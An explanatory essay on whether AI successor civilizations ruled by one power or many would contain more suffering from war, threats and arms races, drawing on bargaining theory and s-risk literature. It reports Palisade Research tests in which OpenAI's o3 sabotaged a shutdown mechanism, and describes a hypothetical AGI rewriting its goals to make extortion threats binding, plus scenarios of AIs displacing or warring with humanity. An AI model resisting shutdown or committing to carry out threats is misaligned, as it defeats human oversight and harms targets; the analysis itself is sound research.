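# Suffering from Conflict in AI Successor Civilizations Ruled by One Power or by Many

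## The two kinds of AI successor civilization

An AI successor civilization is a society in which artificial agents have replaced humans in controlling the world's resources. No such civilization exists, but philosophers and AI researchers discuss the possibility because AI systems may come to outperform people at most of the work that gives people power. Humans might hand over control deliberately, lose it gradually, or lose it in a struggle, and some of them might survive afterward.

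Writers usually sort the possible outcomes by the number of powers at the top. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) shapes the future, and multipolar if several do. Much of the older discussion assumed that one AI would dominate, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more broadly that humans could lose power just as permanently to many AI systems of similar capability that compete and strike deals among themselves. Either kind of successor could therefore displace humanity, and the two might differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

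### One power at the top

The unipolar case is usually called a "singleton", a term from set theory for a set with one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

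The definition leaves the form of government open. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans would all qualify. Bostrom also includes stranger cases that have no ruler. One is a moral code that requires its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on one another, joining benefits even agents who don't care about the code, and it spreads to everyone. If the code is detailed enough to steer the whole society towards common ends, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He would also count a world whose advanced cultures had all come to hold the same values.

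Whether a power is a singleton also depends on what is within its reach. A world government on Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization are within reach, and the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. People living under a superintelligent singleton might not notice it, since it might only guarantee security, enforce a few background conditions, and otherwise leave them alone.

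According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and everyone ends up worse off. His first example is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. He also lists a rush to colonize space that uses up the resources there (a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts this where no singleton exists), and one state or elite gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. Finally, he argues that evolutionary pressure among competitors can slowly push a society towards a miserable state that nobody chose, and that a singleton could change which traits give an advantage.

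The drawback of a singleton is that no outside society can correct it. A badly run state has neighbours that may overtake or invade it. Some of its people may leave, foreign technology comes in, and reformers can copy better societies abroad. None of this helps the subjects of a bad singleton, which might last indefinitely with good enough surveillance. Bostrom nonetheless thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he allows that a good one might keep a variety of societies inside it as insurance.

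### Many powers

In a multipolar order, several agents hold enough power that none can dictate to the rest. At one extreme, a handful of AIs form an oligopoly and deal with each other much as great powers do. Each knows who its rivals are, can join an alliance against the strongest, and can threaten a particular one. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, suits this case. At the other extreme, AIs copy themselves until energy and computing power run short, and the population becomes so large that no single member matters. Economics and evolutionary theory are better tools for this case, since the outcome depends on which kinds of agent multiply.

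Civilizations with very many AIs are much less understood than those with few. In a December 2025 keynote, Millidge asked what a world of trillions of AIs would look like and admitted that people in the field have "no real clue" (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). Any estimate of the suffering in a multipolar order is uncertain for the same reason. Anyone making such an estimate also has to specify which multipolar order they mean, because an argument about five rival AIs may not apply to five trillion.

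### Unified force and unified values

Calling a world a singleton may mean that one agency holds all the force in it or that everyone in it wants the same things, and one can be true without the other.

| | One set of values | Many sets of values |
|---|---|---|
| **One power holds the force** | A ruling AI that has copied its goals into every other agent | A world republic, or a machine that keeps the peace among agents who disagree |
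| **Several powers hold the force** | Separate AI states whose goals have converged | Rival AIs with opposed aims |

The distinction matters because a singleton's unified force rules out war between great powers, while the danger that Bostrom describes as having all the eggs in one basket comes from a single set of values that nobody can oppose. A peacekeeping singleton over a varied population would therefore prevent such wars but only partly avoid that danger, since whoever commands the peacekeeper could end the variety at will.

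The case of converged values and divided force is shakier than it looks. Two AIs may each have the goal "that I control the most territory". Their goals read the same, word for word, and only one of them can succeed. Philosophers call a goal of this kind indexical: it counts as achieved only if the agent achieves it itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give the homely example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and gets no satisfaction from a friend's climbing it. Shared values bring peace reliably only if they concern how the world should be, whoever makes it so. (Even then the parties could fall out over means.)

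Different values, however, need not produce conflict. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* presents a toy model in which some powerholders want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing society, while rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. If most powerholders care little about anything that would get in the way, even a single powerholder with the right values might achieve a great deal. Conflict depends on how far the parties' demands on the same resources clash, so the number of value systems is a poor guide to it.

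### When many copies are one agent

Distinguishing a singleton from a multipolar order requires counting the powers, which is hard for AI systems. A trained model is a file of numbers, and an operator can run many copies of it, or "instances", at once. If a million instances of one model ran the world, they could count as either a singleton or a multipolar order.

Arbel and his co-authors approach the problem through liability law, where courts must decide whom to punish. They count a collection of instances as one agent if it acts to bring about a single, fairly coherent set of goals. They illustrate this with human twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what they want, Anna will confess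 to Betty's misdeeds and sign over her own property to keep it from the courts. The law can then deter the twins only by treating them as one agent.

The same test works for war and threats. Copies of an AI form one party if they do not mind which of them survives so long as their common project goes ahead, but they are many parties if each looks out for itself, even if their code is identical.

This test is good in principle but difficult to apply. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Each copy has its own task and memory, and it is unclear whether they and the original are one agent or eighteen. Copies also diverge as they have different experiences, and developers replace parts of a system until little of the original remains. Nobody can read a model's goals from the numbers that make it up, so observers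 have to infer them from behaviour, but two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Existing systems provide a little evidence. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which the group Palisade Research told AI models to allow their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, and models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. One sentence of a prompt is weak support for that conclusion, because the effect was comparatively small and a model might react to the dramatic wording without having any settled attitude to copies.

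Counting agents is also different from counting those who might suffer. The test by goals works whether or not an AI is conscious, as its proponents insist. A million copies with one shared goal would be a single party to any negotiation, but they might still be a million sufferers, if they can suffer at all. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains why it is hard to count individuals that can move between machines, or that an operator can clone or fork. One alternative is to add up the computation that all the relevant systems perform. That avoids having to decide what counts as one individual, but it leaves open how a given amount of computation translates into minds.

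### Suffering risks

The literature on the worst possible futures uses the term "suffering risk", or "s-risk". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* follows David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in defining s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) requires the suffering to be severe and to vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far.

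The term "s-risk" requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond the present total. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has come about, even though people kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat. Suffering on that scale is easier to imagine given the populations that some writers think possible. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, that would be 10<sup>16</sup> minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today. The estimate is speculative, but if it is roughly right, a future could be good for nearly everyone and still contain an s-risk.

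Sotala and Gloor distinguish this kind of outcome, in which a small fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, from a "net suffering outcome", in which at some time more people lead mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. A future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all of time is even worse.

Baumann, a researcher on s-risks, sorts them by how they come about:

- Incidental s-risks are by-products. Someone pursues a goal in an efficient way that happens to cause great suffering, and is indifferent to it or unwilling to pay for an alternative. An example would be a civilization that runs its economy on the labour of digital minds whose training works through pain.
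- Agential s-risks come from agents who intend the harm, such as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology.
- Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. If animals on a great many planets suffered from hunger, disease and predators as wild animals do on Earth, that would be one.

These risks are classified by cause, so the same kind of suffering can fall into different categories. If settlers carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call the animals' suffering incidental rather than natural. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying of the three kinds because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

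### Which suffering comes from conflict

Baumann classes suffering from war and threats as agential. The Center on Long-Term Risk does the same for conflict between AIs, but notes that none of the AIs involved need to want harm for its own sake. Suffering from conflict can be either agential or incidental, though, so it needs a test of its own. An AI that torments a rival's citizens because the rival refused its demands is acting on purpose. But bystanders who suffer in a war over energy supplies may be victims of indifference, which would make their suffering incidental by Baumann's definitions.

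A workable test for whether suffering results from conflict is to ask whether it would have happened if the parties had reached and kept a settlement. Bargaining theorists are concerned with conflicts whose outcome every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. For example, two states might fight for years and then accept a border they could have agreed on at the start.

War passes the test most clearly, and the suffering of noncombatants counts too. Executed threats also pass. A threat, or extortion, is a promise to do something the target dislikes unless the target makes a concession, when the act isn't worth doing for its own sake. The threatener doesn't have to carry out the harm if the target gives in, but if the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead, someone suffers without the threat having won the concession. Arms races cause harm through the preparations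 each side makes. A power might drive its digital workers harder because its rival does, or run detailed simulations of an enemy's population to predict its moves, and the simulated people might be able to suffer.

Cruelty by a secure ruler is not suffering from conflict, and neither is the exploitation of digital workers by a ruler with no rivals. Suffering in simulations is incidental if an unchallenged AI runs them out of scientific curiosity, but it comes from conflict if an AI runs the same simulations to outguess an enemy. Ordinary market competition is a borderline case, because it can push every producer towards the cheapest and cruellest method even if all of them would welcome a rule against it. The resulting suffering is incidental because the producers are not arming against or threatening each other, but it still counts against a multipolar order.

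Wars fought over the creation of a singleton are the hardest to classify. The military strategist Ben Zweibelson (2023) warns of a catastrophic war between those who have a working AI singleton and those who are trying to build one. An agency that still has to fight such a war is not yet a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it cannot prevent threats to its supremacy. The war therefore takes place in a multipolar world, even though efforts to create a singleton cause it. A comparison that counted only the suffering after the victory would understate the suffering a singleton brings about.

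### Expected suffering

Nobody knows how either order would turn out, so a comparison has to deal in probabilities. The expected suffering of an order is the suffering in each of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of that outcome and added up. Take one unit to be a year of severe suffering for one being:

- A common, small harm: a 1 in 2 chance of 1,000 units gives 500 expected units.
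- A rare, vast harm: a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000,000 units gives 10,000 expected units.

The rare harm counts for twenty times as much, even though it almost certainly will not happen. One kind of civilization could therefore cause less suffering than the other in ninety-nine out of a hundred possible futures and still cause more on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses similar reasoning to argue for attention to worst cases. It holds that a typical future is much further from the worst futures than from one without suffering.

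The result of this arithmetic depends heavily on the estimated chance of the vast harm. If that chance is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two lines come out equal, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. The Center itself lists reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most agents have better uses for their resources than causing suffering.

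The measure also leaves out happiness. Sotala and Gloor point out that a classical utilitarian, who lets happiness offset suffering, might accept an astronomical amount of suffering in exchange for an even larger amount of happiness, so the order with less expected suffering is not necessarily better. The comparison also does not depend on which order is more likely to arise, because it takes each in turn as given.

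### The question

If AI systems succeed humanity, would there be more expected suffering under a single ruling power (a singleton) or under several rival powers (a multipolar order)? Rival powers might fight wars, carry out threats and enter arms races, while a sole ruler might have cruel or mistaken values that nobody could check.

A singleton may intuitively seem better because it has no rivals to fight or race against. The opposite intuition is that many powers would be better, because a single ruler with bad values could impose suffering everywhere and no one could stop it.

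## Why capable AI agents might still fail to make peace

Having rivals makes war possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose to fight. War destroys things that both sides want. If two clever enemies could foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree on a similar result beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is that wars recur despite the losses they cause.

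Fearon argued that the lack of a world government, a common explanation for war, explains why states are free to use force but not why they would use it when a negotiated settlement would leave both sides better off. Likewise, a multipolar order of AIs has no ruler to keep the peace, but this leads to war only if something else prevents its members from settling their disputes.

### The range of possible settlements

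Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute 100 units of some resource, such as energy. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units in the war. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war, because it leaves B with more than 30.

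Fearon calls the set of splits that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. If A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. More destructive wars widen it. For example, if A would expect 60 units from war before costs, raising the cost to each AI from 10 units to 30 would widen the range of A's share from 50–70 units to 30–90.

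Fearon assumes that the parties recognize a single true probability of victory, don't like gambling for its own sake, and can divide the prize however they like. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that there is a range of deals both would prefer to war even if they like risk or can't divide the prize, because fighting would still harm both. For example, they could draw lots at the same odds as the war. A draw that gave A a 60% chance of winning the whole prize would be worth an average of 60 units to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than war for each.

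To explain a war, then, we have to explain why the parties missed an available deal. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) lists private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination as the main reasons artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might miss such a deal. AGIs are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level.

### Private information

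Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. The costs are the same as before.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| What A expects from war | 70 | 30 |
| What B expects from war | 10 | 50 |
| The most that A can get by agreement | 90 | 50 |

A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 50 units, B accepts whether it is weak or strong. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 30. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B being weak. Demanding 90 then gives A an expected 90*q* + 30(1 − *q*), which is more than 50 whenever *q* is above one third. An A that thinks the two cases equally likely will therefore demand 90, expecting 60, and will fight every strong B it meets.

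A's gamble was reasonable because the odds were favorable on average, but A lost. Both sides ended up worse off than they needed to be, since a split of 45 units for A and 55 for a strong B would have been better for each than fighting.

A strong B cannot solve this problem just by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say so too. If A believed the claim and lowered its demand from 90 to 50, a weak B's share would rise from 10 to 50. A therefore learns nothing from the claim. Fearon finds the same problem in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they knew that Russia had a reason to bluff. A warning is more believable if a weaker party would be unwilling to give it. Mobilizing an army can work in this way, but it also makes war more likely.

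Sometimes a party could prove its strength but has good reason not to. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence, but explaining to the Russians how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

Conflict can be harder to avoid when other powers are watching. A leader may fight over something minor so that third parties don't expect easy concessions. An AI with a hundred rivals would have more reason to do this than an AI with one.

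### Inability to commit

Wars can also happen when each side knows everything about the other. Suppose A and B now divide 100 units in each of two rounds, and the winner of a first-round war takes all the units in both rounds. A is weaker at first and would win with probability 0.4. Both know that an upgrade will raise this to 0.9 by the second round, when A will be able to dictate terms. War still costs each side 10 units.

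In the second round, B can expect nothing from fighting (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so A can demand all 100 units. In the first round, A can offer B at most 100 units. Peace therefore gives B at most 100 units in total, while an immediate attack gives it an expected 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110, so B attacks. Both would have done better if B had received 60 units in each round, with B getting 120 instead of 110 and A getting 80 instead of 70. A would sign a treaty promising this split, but B knows that A would gain by breaking it after the upgrade.

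Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Whether the two sides fight depends heavily on the size of the shift. If the upgrade raised A's chance of winning to only 0.6, B could still demand 30 units in the second round. A could then keep the peace by giving B 85 units in the first, for a total of 115. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are behind several kinds of war that scholars usually treat separately, including preventive wars like this one, wars in which each side hopes to strike first, and disputes over things that confer power, such as high ground.

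The lottery over an indivisible prize has the same weakness. If A lost the draw, it would have nothing but could still expect 50 units from fighting. Powell therefore treats such disputes as commitment problems rather than as a separate cause of war.

### Miscoordination

Even if A and B know each other's strength and can bind themselves to any agreement, they still have to choose one. In the first example, any split that gave A between 50 and 70 would have kept the peace, but A would prefer 70 and B would prefer 50.

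Game theorists illustrate this kind of problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. In an AI version, two AIs, A and B, might each commit either to being flexible or to holding firm before learning what the other has done. If A holds firm, it accepts nothing below 68 units, and if B holds firm, it accepts nothing below 48. These demands add up to 116, which is more than there is to divide, so if both hold firm, they go to war.

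| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 52, B gets 48 |
| **A is firm** | A gets 68, B gets 32 | War: A expects 50, B expects 30 |

An AI that is sure its rival will hold firm does better to be flexible. But once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival is flexible, holding firm is the better choice. If each AI puts that chance at 30%, both will hold firm and they will fight. A more destructive war would make them more careful. If each side stood to lose 40 units, holding firm would be the better choice only if the chance were above 80%.

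Fearon leaves this cause out because he assumes that rational parties will find an efficient peace if one is available. He thinks it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate if that were their only problem, since they could talk. This is convincing when both sides want the same outcome. But in Chicken they want different outcomes, and each can gain by committing first, which may set off a race to commit.

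### Are these all the causes?

Clifton and colleagues believe that their taxonomy is exhaustive "except for a few implausible edge cases". They argue this informally from a theorem that Kalai and others published in 2010. The theorem applies to agents who have full information, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can base their choices on a shared random signal. For such agents, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. If peace is not an equilibrium, the agents must therefore lack full information, the ability to make such commitments, or a shared random signal.

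In the remaining cases, a peaceful equilibrium exists but the agents fail to reach it. They might misjudge each other, as in the game of Chicken, or they might both settle on a worse equilibrium, which Clifton and colleagues think unlikely. They also mention the stranger possibility that an agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects that its opponent punishes cooperators.

The argument has a gap that could matter for AI. An agent counts as rational here if it maximizes expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best average result according to its own beliefs and goals. Two such agents can still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose A and B have inspected each other's weapons, and each puts its own chance of winning at 0.8. Each then expects 70 units from war, and no division of 100 units can give both that much. Fearon rules this out by following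 the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate. AIs with different designs or training might not meet that standard, and showing each other more secrets would not help them.

Powell adds another cause, the cost of staying armed. A power may prefer a war now to paying forever for the forces that deter its rival. This fits the taxonomy if it is treated as a commitment problem, since rivals who could bind themselves never to attack would not need deterrence, though it shows how broad that category is.

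The taxonomy also leaves out some conflicts, because it covers only those in which every party would have preferred some other available outcome. An AI might rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything less than its favourite settlement, or it might act out of spite. Clifton and colleagues consider such extreme preferences unlikely, though milder versions would narrow the bargaining range and make the other causes more dangerous. Fearon likewise sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm. An AI ruler might also benefit from a war that harms its subordinates.

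Even a complete list would not show how often war happens. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the private-information example, too, whether war occurs depends on which type B happens to be. This seriously limits estimates of expected suffering.

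### How AIs could make peace more easily

Human governments find it hard to prove what they intend, partly because nobody can look inside a leader's head. AIs might be able to let each other do something close to that. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an AI could let its counterpart examine copies of it until the counterpart was satisfied about the AI's commitments.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe an earlier result by Tennenholtz in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can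 gain by switching to another program.

Private information is harder to deal with, because proving one thing may reveal another. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine two countries close to war over territory. The second country's army may be weak or strong, and the country has a vulnerable point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess. It could send inspectors to measure the army, but they would also discover the vulnerable point. If the second country is strong, it may therefore refuse inspection, and if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, they go to war.

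DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party commits to revealing its private information and keeping to an agreed settlement if the other party has made a matching commitment. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other party. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure for itself can then be an equilibrium, even where private information would otherwise have led to war.

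Two AIs might put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could read each other's code in full, but could send out only what their commitments allowed. If a copy tried to smuggle out anything else, the box would delete its contents. The AIs could then learn that an army was strong without learning where it was vulnerable, and they would need no mediator.

Being able to prove their strength may sometimes be enough to make agents disclose it. If a strong B can prove its strength, A will assume that a silent B is weak. The strongest agents then have a reason to reveal their strength, followed by the next strongest, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if disclosure takes too many resources or exposes a vulnerability, which is why DiGiovanni and Clifton want disclosure to be conditional.

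Finally, AIs might be able to make promises they could not later break. Clifton and colleagues describe a "value handshake", in which the parties jointly build a successor AI whose goal is to act according to their treaty. In the two-round example, A and B could hand control to a successor that gave B 60 units in each round. A's upgrade would no longer matter, because A would no longer be in charge. If such a successor took over all the force its makers had held, and no other power was within reach, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, so the most thorough way for rival AIs to make peace might be to replace themselves with a single power.

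### What could stand in the way

All of this takes time to build, which an AI in a close race might not have. Clifton and colleagues describe agents that are opaque to each other but could design more transparent successors. If designing them is slow and difficult, an agent that tries may fall behind rivals that put the same effort into gaining power. This pressure would probably be greatest early on, while several AIs are still becoming more powerful.

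Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive war before they can design a successor or understand a rival's inner workings. They would then be little better than humans at proving their intentions or keeping their promises.

Both problems might fade as AIs improve, but others might last. An AI civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that it can only be discovered by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. A rival would also have to verify that the information it received was genuine. The simulations themselves might also cause suffering.

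DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an idealized standard and say that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough to meet it. An agent would have to show that the code it had disclosed controlled its behaviour. In a neural network, commitments may be implicit in a vast number of learned parameters, so AIs from different developers might be unable to read each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Some programs cooperate with any program that cooperates with them, instead of only with exact copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt these to private information, but the adapted programs leave the agent slightly open to exploitation.

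Even with perfect transparency, agents could make incompatible commitments. The theorem guarantees that peaceful equilibria exist, but it doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. A split that gives A 52 units and a split that gives A 68 can both be equilibria, and A and B were fighting over which of these to adopt in the game of Chicken. Inspection helps only if it happens before both sides have bound themselves, and an agent may have to commit without being sure what its rival has committed to.

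One partial remedy is for agents to agree in advance that if their commitments clash, they will turn to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that fails. Another, which *Boomerang* proposes, is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that the parties can see what the others have done and withdraw. But rivals would have to adopt the same rule before making their demands, which is itself a coordination problem.

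Greater openness does not always reduce the risk of war. Clifton and colleagues warn that somewhat more credible commitments could embolden agents to make more threats and carry them out, even if perfect credibility and disclosure would bring peace. They mention internal game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk that supports this, but outsiders cannot check it. Learning more about an opponent can also reveal that no acceptable deal will last. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain about Hitler's aims and concluded that it could not satisfy them.

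The optimists' case therefore looks strongest for a mature civilization whose members have had time to make themselves readable to one another and agree on how to bargain, and weakest for the period when AIs are first gaining power. That period might be short compared with what follows, but AIs could make hasty commitments during it that outlast it.

### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein uses the same model to argue that a war between humans and AIs of roughly equal power is a serious possibility. In his version, war destroys a fraction of the prize. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of it from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. He then looks for reasons the two sides might fail to agree on such a split.

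One reason AI agents might fail to make peace is that they may disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. There has also been no war between humans and AIs to serve as a guide. Humans might assume that AIs will always be docile tools and consider their own victory certain. Rival AIs presumably wouldn't make that mistake about each other, and AIs of similar design might assess each other more easily than humans could, but they would still have no earlier war between AIs to learn from.

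Goldstein's argument about shifting power applies more fully to conflict between AIs. He expects AIs to gain abilities quickly and sometimes abruptly, especially if they improve themselves, so humans could not trust an AI to keep a bargain after it had grown stronger. Two AIs could have the same worry about each other. If they improved at the same pace, their relative power would stay the same and they would have no reason for a preventive war. But if either might suddenly pull ahead, each would have a reason to attack first. A compromise over self-improvement is difficult because any improvement it allowed would itself shift the balance of power. Goldstein's remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities, but someone would have to enforce that cap between sovereign AIs.

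Goldstein also asks what would keep a war limited once it had begun. In one of his games, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often keep wars limited by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a border, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein argues that many of these lines would be missing between humans and AIs, since AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return.

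Rival AIs would have similar things to lose, so each could offer to spare the other's data centres, for instance. But if any copy of an AI can take part in the fighting, there may be no clear line between soldiers and civilians, and so no obvious group for both sides to leave unharmed.

Goldstein limits his argument to parties of comparable strength, because a vastly stronger party loses almost nothing by fighting. The model therefore fits a multipolar order of a handful of well-matched AIs, but not one with a single very powerful AI and many weak ones.

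## Why threats can pay, and why some are carried out

A power can profit from threats without fighting anyone, but it may carry them out if its targets refuse its demands. Among rival AIs, carrying out threats could cause suffering even where war is rare. The suffering might be especially severe because a threatener has a reason to choose whatever its target would find hardest to bear.

### Threats, deterrence and trade

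*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, models coercion as a game with two choices on each side. The victim complies or resists, and the threatener accepts the result or punishes the victim. Ellsberg uses the same game for blackmail, where the threatener wants the victim to hand something over, and for deterrence, where the threatener wants the victim to refrain from something, such as an attack. In both cases, once the victim has resisted, punishment hurts the threatener too and no longer achieves anything.

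A threat is therefore somewhat implausible from the start. Ellsberg lists four ways to make it believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seem irrational. (Hitler, he adds, really was irrational.)

The victim must also believe that complying will help. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, points out that people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to change their behaviour. Every effective threat therefore includes a promise of better treatment for complying. An AI that wanted to extort a rival would have to make both believable.

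Threats are hard to distinguish from trade. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask how blackmail differs from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The usual answer compares each deal with a default, which is what the parties would have done without it. A customer who buys the latte is better off than if the café had never existed, but someone who pays an extortionist is worse off than if the extortionist had never existed. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, also finds little difference between extortion and an offer of trade apart from the default.

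The default is often unclear. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. A complete egoist would otherwise walk past, so such a law technically extorts help from him, but most people benefit from living under it. The difference between extortion and deterrence matters less for the amount of suffering, because an AI that torments captives after a rival crosses a border hurts them as much as one that torments them over an unpaid ransom.

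### When threats pay

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A threatener demands *d* from each of many targets, and a share *r* of them concede. It punishes every target that refuses, and each punishment reduces the threatener's payoff by *c* and the target's by *H*.

The threatener gains an average of *rd* − (1 − *r*)*c* per threat, which is positive when *r* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *d*). If *d* is 10, *c* is 1 and *H* is 100, the threshold is 1/11, so the threatener gains on average if more than about 9% of targets concede.

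| Share of targets that concede | Threatener's average gain per threat | Targets' average loss per threat from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | 0, if the threatener knows the odds and makes no threats |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

A threatener never has to punish anyone if all targets concede, and has no reason to make threats if it knows that all of them will refuse. Harm occurs when some targets concede and the threatener can't tell which. The harm per threat is greatest when just enough targets concede to make threats profitable. When a tenth of targets concede, the threatener does an average of 90 units of damage for a profit of a tenth of a unit. A population that resists often, but not often enough to make threats unprofitable, can therefore suffer more from each threat than one that always concedes.

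The threshold doesn't depend on *H*, the size of the harm. A larger threat may persuade more targets to concede, and the threatener risks losing more only if carrying it out would take more resources. Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made the same point about deterrence: a threat that succeeds is never carried out, so it can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. A threatener that expects to succeed therefore has little reason to keep its threats proportionate.

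A target that would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if punished may still refuse, because it doubts the threat will be carried out. With these numbers, it does better to refuse if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 10%. It may also refuse because giving in could attract more threats. If giving in once brought ten more demands of the same size, and the target met those too, it would lose 110 in total, which is more than the 100 it would lose if punished.

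### Why a threatener would go through with it

The model assumes that the threatener always punishes refusal, but many human threateners would back down. Schelling describes a stage, after a threat fails but before the punishment, when both sides would like to undo the commitment. They may still fail because it can be undone in several ways and each side prefers a different one.

An AI might be able to remove its own option of backing down from a threat. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that rewrites its goals so that breaking its word counts as a heavy loss, and lets others see the change. The AGI would then rather punish a target that refused than back down. The change would make its threats more persuasive, but would also make it carry out those that failed.

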